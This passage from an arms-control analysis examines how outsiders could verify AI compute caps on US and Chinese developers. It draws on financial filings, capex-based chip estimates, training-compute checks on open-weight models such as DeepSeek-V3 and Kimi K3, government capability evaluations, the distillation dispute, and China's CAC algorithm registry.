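The Amazon figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), the Alphabet figure from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), the Microsoft figure from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), and the Meta figure from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026).

The companies don't all count the same things as spending. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta includes repayments on leased equipment, and Amazon's total rises to $78.7 billion when finance leases are included. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined spending at over $210 billion, up 84% in a year.

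Not all the money goes to AI. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon raised the plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, so the extra $20 billion did not necessarily buy more compute. Still, Amazon (2026) attributed most of a $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases of property and equipment to AI.

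Listed investors disclose some information about unlisted developers. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that its investment in OpenAI, which is unlisted, reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft then held between 27% and 33% of OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI lost roughly $9–12 billion that quarter. A year later, the same investment added $0.2 billion to Microsoft's income. Changes in the size or value of a stake can outweigh operating losses, so this gain doesn't show that OpenAI had become profitable.

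### What Anthropic's listing brought out

Anthropic published almost nothing about its finances until it decided to sell shares. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, which it made public on 26 October. Some of its contents had already come out. On 29 September, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cited a Reuters report that the company had lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge, and had committed to $518 billion of compute.

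An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mostly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of the company's convertible notes.

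Anthropic also disclosed $895.4 billion of future purchase and lease commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about half of that falls between 2031 and 2045, and $213.8 billion is in contracts that are conditional or can still be terminated. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of likely compute payments. In the twelve months after September, $69.8 billion is due. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for unused capacity, so this figure doesn't show how much compute it will use or how it will divide that compute between training and serving customers.

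The most useful disclosure for an arms controller was Anthropic's warning, in the section on risks, that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. The policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning is directly relevant to the sample pledge to limit AI systems doing AI research.

Anthropic had a legal reason to include the warning. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement omits a required material fact, so lawyers prefer to list too many risks, which makes a warning weak evidence that the event has happened. The October version had 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's warning gave Beijing grounds to ask questions, but it didn't show how much research the company's models were doing.

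### Chinese companies, from most open to least

Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong and publish quarterly results much as American companies do. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It reported capital spending of about 31.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) for the third quarter of 2025, compared with $24.0 billion at Alphabet.

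Baidu wrote off 16.2 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) of long-lived assets that quarter because some of its infrastructure no longer met current standards of computing efficiency. Accounting rules required the write-off, which a company trying to look strong to a foreign rival would hardly have volunteered.

Tencent, which is listed only in Hong Kong, also reports quarterly, although the exchange does not require it. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was 13.0 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion), down 24% from a year earlier. Executives said on the earnings call, which U.S. officials could also listen to, that the supply of AI chips was limiting this spending.

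Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses. Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan and a loss of 2.96 billion yuan for 2024. It spent about 2.2 billion yuan ($300 million) on research, about 70% of it on computing services. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. As at Anthropic, more than half of the loss came from accounting charges rather than from running the business.

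Filings are most useful for ruling out compute cap violations by companies this small, which could hardly afford them. The $650 million run in the earlier example would have cost twice Zhipu's entire research budget for 2024. Zhipu could have carried it out only if somebody else had paid, such as a local government offering cheap computing, or if its accounts were false. The same run would be too small a share of Microsoft's spending to stand out in its accounts.

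The unlisted companies reveal much less. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is among China's largest buyers of AI chips and publishes no full accounts. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, roughly half of it on AI processors. The figure came from people who knew the plan, the same kind of source used in stories about American laboratories. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has no public shareholders, and most of what it has disclosed about its costs is in technical reports.

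Unlike most unlisted companies, Huawei publishes audited annual accounts. For 2024 it reported revenue of 862 billion yuan and research spending of 180 billion yuan, but those totals cover phones, telecoms equipment and cars as well as AI, and the accounts don't include the number of AI chips it made.

### What Chinese law keeps from foreign regulators

A Chinese company with foreign shareholders has to satisfy two governments. China's Securities Law bars foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also forbids anyone to give them documents about securities business without official consent. The Data Security Law of 2021 similarly requires consent before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency that asks for it.

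Rules from 2023 go further for companies that list abroad, including in Hong Kong. A company needs approval before it gives banks, auditors or foreign regulators any document containing state secrets or the internal "work secrets" of government bodies. Auditors may not take working papers they produce in mainland China out of the mainland without official approval. Another 2023 rule bars banks and lawyers from writing listing documents that disparage Chinese laws, policies or business conditions. A developer with a sensitive state contract could therefore report the income in a broad category and lawfully omit what it had built.

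For years these restrictions also kept American inspectors from examining the auditors. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that would ban trading in companies whose auditors the inspectors could not examine. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator said it had obtained full access for the first time. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong.

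Fred Iklé's point about penalties applies here. Beijing had objected to inspections on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy, but gave way when refusal threatened its companies' access to American capital. But the concession covered auditors' papers, which are much less sensitive than an AI laboratory's logs. The seven failures are also a reason for outsiders not to rely too heavily on audited Chinese figures. The auditors had not done enough to support the accounts, though this doesn't prove the accounts were wrong.

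Investors sometimes catch false accounts in China. In January 2020 the American short seller Muddy Waters, which profits when share prices fall, circulated an anonymous report on Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York. The report's researchers had recorded more than 11,000 hours of video in its shops and counted the customers. In April, less than a year after listing, Luckin admitted that an executive had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. Outsiders can't observe AI training runs the way they can observe customers in a shop, and this kind of research has become riskier. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five employees.

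### From dollars to chips

Capital spending can give a rough number of AI chips. Microsoft is a convenient example because it reports what share of the money goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The estimate is

N = C × s × a / p

where C is capital spending, s is the share spent on short-lived assets, a is the share of those assets that goes into AI servers and p is the full cost per AI chip, including its part of the server, memory and network.

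Microsoft reported capital spending (C) of $45.2 billion for the quarter, with about 75% of it (s), or $33.9 billion, going to short-lived assets. The other two inputs are assumptions. If 70% of the $33.9 billion went to AI chips (a) at a price of $50,000 each (p), Microsoft bought about 475,000 AI chips in the quarter. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Low estimate | High estimate |
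|---|---|---|
| AI share (a) of 50% or 90% | 339,000 | 610,000 |
| Cost per chip (p) of $80,000 or $30,000 | 297,000 | 791,000 |
| Both together | 212,000 | 1,017,000 |

The chip estimate depends most on the cost per chip, which Microsoft doesn't publish. It also depends on the disclosed share, which was about 66% in the previous three quarters and only 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). An analyst who still used 50% would estimate 316,000 chips, a third too few.

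Figures from Amazon provide a partial check on the method. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, as 鲍 reported, which comes to about 568,000 in a 92-day quarter. Fitzgerald puts spending by Amazon's cloud business at $51.1 billion. Amazon doesn't disclose how much of this goes to servers and networking, but Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on them. Using that share in the formula, with the same a and p as before, gives 465,000 chips. Jassy's figure is 22% higher, perhaps because Amazon designs many of its own chips and gets them more cheaply. The method seems to give the right order of magnitude, but one loosely worded remark isn't enough to confirm it.

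If all of Microsoft's estimated 475,000 chips matched those in the earlier training example, they could complete about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in ninety days. The low and high estimates give 0.7 × 10²⁷ and 3.2 × 10²⁷. An outsider could say with some confidence that one quarter's purchases would be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but couldn't tell whether anyone had exceeded it. Microsoft also rents chips to other companies in many countries, and its capital spending doesn't show who used them. An analyst who adds a tenant's rental costs to Microsoft's capital spending counts the same chips twice.

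The formula also works on Alibaba's accounts. With Alphabet's 65% split and the same assumptions, $4.4 billion would buy about 40,000 chips. But the range of possible chip counts is wider than Microsoft's, because export controls push Chinese companies to use a mixture of weaker Nvidia chips, domestic chips and capacity rented abroad. Analysts therefore learn more by tracing the chips themselves.

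### Countries or listings?

Alibaba's accounts disclose more about its AI spending than OpenAI is required to disclose about its own. Zhipu's prospectus itemizes computing costs that an unlisted American laboratory can keep private. Disclosure of spending therefore differs more between listed and unlisted companies than between American and Chinese ones. Unlisted companies in the United States don't have to publish even basic accounts, while those in China submit annual reports to a public register but can choose to hide the financial figures.

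A developer's country still affects what outsiders can learn about it in two ways. American investors and regulators can demand documents in court, while Chinese secrecy law limits what their counterparts can obtain, even from a listed company. More of the leading American developers are also publicly traded. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, went public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei remain private. Beijing has some control over how many Chinese developers go public, because a Chinese company must register a foreign share offering with the securities regulator, and officials can block it on national security grounds.

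## Chinese open-weight models and technical reports

DeepSeek publishes no financial accounts, but anyone can download its main models and examine their parameters. Anyone can do the same with the GLM models from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their best models. American officials can therefore examine leading Chinese models more closely than Chinese officials can examine leading American ones, which reverses the usual asymmetry for this kind of evidence.

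### What the files and the reports contain

An open-weight release is a set of very large files containing the model's parameters, usually posted on Hugging Face, plus a settings file that specifies how the parameters fit together. The parameter count is hard to fake because it determines the size of the files. For example, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family distinct from Moonshot's Kimi K2, has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter.

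The settings also show how much of the model processes each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek and Moonshot build "mixtures of experts", which divide most of the parameters among many small networks and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only 104.2 billion for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

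An outsider with enough chips can run an open-weight model, measure its abilities and see which requests it refuses. But the weight files don't record how much text the developer used for training, where the text came from or how many chips training took. For those facts, outsiders depend on the technical report, if the developer writes one and chooses to include them.

Moonshot's 47-page report on K3 explains the architecture in detail. It also describes a test in which K3 sped up four pieces of chip-level code, cutting the running time of one that is central to DeepSeek's models by 55.1%. The sample pledge on AI research would limit this kind of work. The test shows that K3 can do some of it, but doesn't show how much of Moonshot's research K3 does.

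### Do DeepSeek-V3's figures add up?

DeepSeek's best-known disclosure is that it trained V3, a model it released in December 2024, for about $5.6 million. Outsiders can check the figures behind that claim against one another. Training on one token takes roughly six operations for each active parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore about

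C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives N as 37 billion, which anyone can confirm from the weights, and D as 14.8 trillion, which nobody can. Together they imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The report also says that pre-training, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million chip-hours (9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds) on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Each chip must therefore have averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second. The H100's rated maximum is about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. The average would be 35% of the 16-bit maximum or 17% of the 8-bit one. Meta reported 38–43% of the 16-bit maximum for its largest Llama 3 model, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible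 and don't require unusual efficiency. DeepSeek also says it used 2,048 chips and finished pre-training in less than two months, which is consistent with the 54 days that many chips would take to supply those hours.

This check would expose a chip-hour figure that was far too low for the reported number of tokens. If DeepSeek had claimed only 400,000 chip-hours, for example, each chip would have had to run faster than its 8-bit maximum. But the check would not reveal whether DeepSeek had reported half the true number of both tokens and chip-hours, because the implied speed would be the same.

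Even so, the check is useful for verifying a compute cap. V3's training run used about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. At the same speed, a run at that threshold would have taken 81 million chip-hours, or four and a half years on 2,048 chips, so to hide it DeepSeek would also have had to lie about how many chips it used.

The $5.6 million is much less than the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek added two short later stages to reach 2.788 million chip-hours, then multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the hourly rent doesn't cover salaries either. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for the last stage can hardly include the computing used to develop R1. A compute cap that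 counted only final runs would have the same gap, since a developer could run any number of experiments without reaching it.

### The same sum for newer models

The formula also works for later models whose developers give a token count. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) both give one. Nvidia's model catalogue lists the size of Kimi K3's text training data as undisclosed, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that Moonshot used a number of tokens between K2's total and V4-Pro's.

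| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Even without a token count, K3's weights make a pre-training run of 10²⁶ operations look unlikely. Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach that total, almost five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

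The estimates cover only pre-training. The final stage of training took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, but that share can be far larger in newer models. In October 2026 Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The formula would not count this extra compute.

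The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26. It did not score Moonshot or Zhipu. Developers could disclose far more than any of these companies do in a typical report. The K2-Horizon team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints (copies of the parameters, most of them saved partway through training). An outsider could start from one checkpoint, train on the stated data and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. This would directly test the claimed token count, which nobody can do with the final weights alone.

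### What American government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models soon after their release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

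GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that required developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

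Independent test results are also less favorable than the developers' own claims. DeepSeek's report suggests that V4-Pro trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. CAISI (2026) put its overall lag at about eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune models for public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions may leak into the training data.

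CAISI combines results using a method adapted from school examinations. It models the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts any number to a probability. Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's.

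Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before its weights were public. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, having run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

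### Three months behind, or eight?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it widened because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

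These gaps are much shorter than CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, partly because K3.1 Pro is a newer and stronger model. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real gap between the two countries could therefore be smaller or larger than estimated, depending on what models each has not released.

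### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. DeepSeek used it openly when it trained V3 on outputs from R1. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and distillation was the "critical core" of their AI development. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount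 of data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

If the accusation is right, the technical reports left out an important part of how the companies made their models, and no one could find it by examining the weights. A model that sometimes calls itself Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers, but it could also have picked up the name from web pages. The American companies whose models answered the questions would have better evidence in their account records.

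However, the dates in the advisory's list for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The advisory includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1. But only some of the GPT-4 family, among the American models listed, existed when DeepSeek trained the original V3, so the rest of the list can't show that the $5.6 million figure was misleading.

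Moonshot has rejected the charge. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a company representative said that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its progress came mainly from original changes to its architecture. Outsiders can confirm from the weights that the architecture is unusual, but a model with an original architecture can still be trained on another model's answers. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without outputs from American models, but the company could have collected them before then.

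The dispute provides evidence both for and against the critics' second premise, that a Chinese breach would stay concealed. Chinese publications did not expose the alleged distillation, and the advisory came 21 months after V3. But the American government learned enough to name six companies, because those companies had used American services. A training run on chips inside China would not leave similar records with an American company.

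### Are Chinese developers keeping their best weights?

Some Chinese companies have kept their strongest models closed for years. In 2025, Alibaba released the weights of many smaller Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. Tests of downloadable models therefore never covered all the models Chinese developers had.

佘 writes that from late July 2026 until K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost over ability. They may have been holding back stronger models, but a chip shortage would have produced the same pattern. Moonshot had paused new subscriptions in July because it lacked compute.

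Moonshot still publishes the weights of its flagship models, after a short delay. It began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It met that deadline, releasing them 12 days after sales began.

Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working software attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This was a sensible precaution, and the company announced it. But a foreign government testing the published weights would underestimate what Moonshot could do in the area that worries governments most.

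An agreement to cap training compute could make the published models even less informative. Moonshot and DeepSeek release weights to gain users and prestige. A developer that had secretly exceeded the cap would have a strong reason to keep that model private and continue publishing smaller ones, whose parameter and token counts would be consistent with the cap.

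## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

A developer in China that keeps a model's parameters private may still have to describe the model to the Chinese government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs an algorithm registry in which companies file details of certain algorithms and generative AI services. The CAC publishes part of each filing, so foreigners can read that part too.

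### Two filing duties

The first duty dates from March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or that assign work to people such as delivery drivers. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) require a company to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. The company has ten working days after launch to file, so it must notify the CAC rather than seek its permission.

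The second duty took effect in August 2023 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires only a security assessment and the same filing as the 2022 rules, but the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the first.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes how the two procedures work, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024. The older filing is largely a formality. For the newer one, officials test the model before its release, and the developer may have to retrain it several times to pass. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has called the system little more than registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers it closer to licensing.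 The lawyers described a process that supports Sheehan's view, though they also said the procedure kept changing.

An app that only calls someone else's filed model needs a lighter step, which the CAC calls registration, at a provincial office.

### From application to filing number

The most detailed official description of the process is a guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company launching a chatbot there starts with the older algorithm filing, for which it submits a signed commitment, a statement of who is responsible for the algorithm's security, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish.

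Companies have to provide more than that on the online form. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out some of the form's contents from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name every dataset used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code.

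For the generative AI filing, the company gets a form from the provincial office, tests its own model and submits the results, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials receive one set of test accounts with the company's extra content filters switched on and another with them switched off, so they can see the model's output without them. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, and then national officials do their own review. If the model passes, the CAC issues a filing number. By February 2026, the average filing in Beijing took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

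The company's self-assessment follows a technical standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2024 version required at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer, which prevented a model from passing by refusing everything.

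The 31 risks include political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A model could do well on all of them and still be very good at hacking. The standard also requires an assessment of the supply chain for the model's hardware and software. Officials could learn from it which chips the company depends on, but it is meant to check that supplies are secure, so it need not include the number of chips used in training.

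### More than twelve hundred services

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gives the latest official totals. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give the earlier totals below. The 2024 figures are the 2025 totals minus the 2025 additions.

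| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reported 48 filings in January and February. The two-month total had risen to 133 by September and October.

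These totals are a poor guide to how many companies train large models. Mercedes-Benz, for example, completed a filing in 2025 for an in-car assistant that uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video business. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) called it the first model from a foreign company to be approved in the city.

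Filings are concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 325 by 28 October 2026, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about 26% of the national total. Its share in January was 30%, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The southern province of Guangdong had 266 by 24 November, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about a fifth of the national total. Shanghai had 211 registered apps by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

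The lists also show who is active and what they sell. The first list, published in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. A year later, the first approved chatbots came from Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax and others (Fan 2023, *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*). That group also included two research institutes, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Uses have since spread from chatbots to cars and phones. Ten of the services filed between July and October 2026 run on phones, and one is for "human-like interaction", the regulator's term for products such as AI companions.

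The lists do not cover everything on the market, so an outsider can't assume that a product missing from them doesn't exist. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of June. Some of the 14,000 may have broken other rules, so the comparison doesn't show how many had failed to file.

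The CAC does not publish failed filings either. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 large models in China, and about 45% of them had completed a filing. Bit Wise points out that the others had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 belonged to academic institutions that may never have planned a public release.

### What one entry reveals

The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network, is one of the first 30. Public algorithm entries usually have six short fields, including the algorithm's basic principles and how it operates. Weibo's description amounts to the formula

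H = (S + D + P) × r

where H is a topic's score, S is how much people search for it, D is how much they discuss it, P is how widely it spreads and r is a coefficient for how much users interact with it.

Under this formula, heavy searching alone may not put a topic at the top, because a low r would reduce the whole score. The entry doesn't explain how Weibo measures any of the four quantities. The formula also has no term for editors, even though the 2022 rules require companies to set up manual intervention and to promote "mainstream value orientations" in hot search lists. Sheehan and Du concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the description.

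Entries for generative AI services are even shorter. They list the province, model name, company, filing number and date, but don't describe how the model works. They can still reveal commercial plans. "Apple Intelligence" appeared in July 2026 among seven services for phones, before Apple had announced a Chinese launch date, as NetEase noted. Apps must also display the name and number of the filed model they use, so a researcher could work out, app by app, which developers' models other Chinese companies rely on.

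The national notices come out every two months. A service that completed its filing on 1 September would have appeared in the notice of 20 November, 80 days later, although provincial offices often publish sooner. This delay hardly matters for a public chatbot, because anyone in China can already see the product.

### What the regulator knows and foreigners don't

The next table compares what the Guangzhou guide and the registry's user manual require with what the CAC publishes.

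| Information | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Company, product and filing number | Yes | Yes |
| How the algorithm works | Yes | Short summary for algorithm filings only |
| Names and sources of training datasets | Yes | No |
| Security assessment | Yes | No |
| Blocked keywords and test questions | Yes | No |
| Test accounts without content filters | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Not among the listed items | No |

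The Chinese government therefore knows far more about public AI services than a foreign reader of the registry does. It also gets access to them before release, which no American state law on frontier developers gives officials. For these services, the Chinese government may know more about its own companies than the American government knows about its own.

How well the CAC understands the information is less clear. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting in which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a more recent legal study of generative AI filings, argues that the authorities don't fully carry out their duties and that the rules for reviewing filings are incomplete. 刘田龙 (2025) criticises the older algorithm filings for having unclear contents and no proper mechanism for making information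 public.

The penalty for obtaining a filing with false information is also small. The 2022 rules allow a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) in serious cases. Losing permission to operate would hurt a company much more, but only if it wanted to sell the product in China.

The registry's main weakness for checking the sample pledges is that the 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could exceed a compute cap, use the resulting model to design its successor and never have to file either one. Military models would be exempt for the same reason. The registry would therefore be of little use for checking the pledge on nuclear decisions or the limit on AI systems doing AI research, even if Beijing published every document in it.

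China's filing system could help slightly with incident notification. The 2023 measures require companies to report illegal content and illegal uses of their services to the authorities. If a user of a filed chatbot caused serious harm, Beijing might have trouble claiming that it did not know. But those reports are not public, and the rule might not cover an accident inside a laboratory.

### Could Beijing share the private part?

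The most useful number for a compute cap would be the amount of training data. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires a company to explain the sources, types and scale of its training data when inspectors ask. AGORA's English text has "models" instead of "scale", but the Chinese word, 规模, means size or scale. With the amount of training data and the number of active parameters, the CAC could estimate pre-training compute as outsiders do for open-weight models.

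For Kimi K3, this would replace an assumed range of token counts with a single figure. If that figure were 25 trillion, for example, pre-training would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The CAC could then tell Washington only that the run was below the cap and keep the token count secret, which would partly avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. The estimate would still exclude reinforcement learning and rely on the company's own token count.

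Sharing whole files would be much harder. Blocked keyword lists would show foreigners what the party censors, which would embarrass Beijing without helping anyone verify a compute cap. Both sets of rules also require officials to protect commercial secrets, and the 2023 measures extend this to state secrets. The Chinese study of generative AI filings proposes a mechanism for sharing the information among China's own agencies, which suggests that even they do not yet share it routinely.

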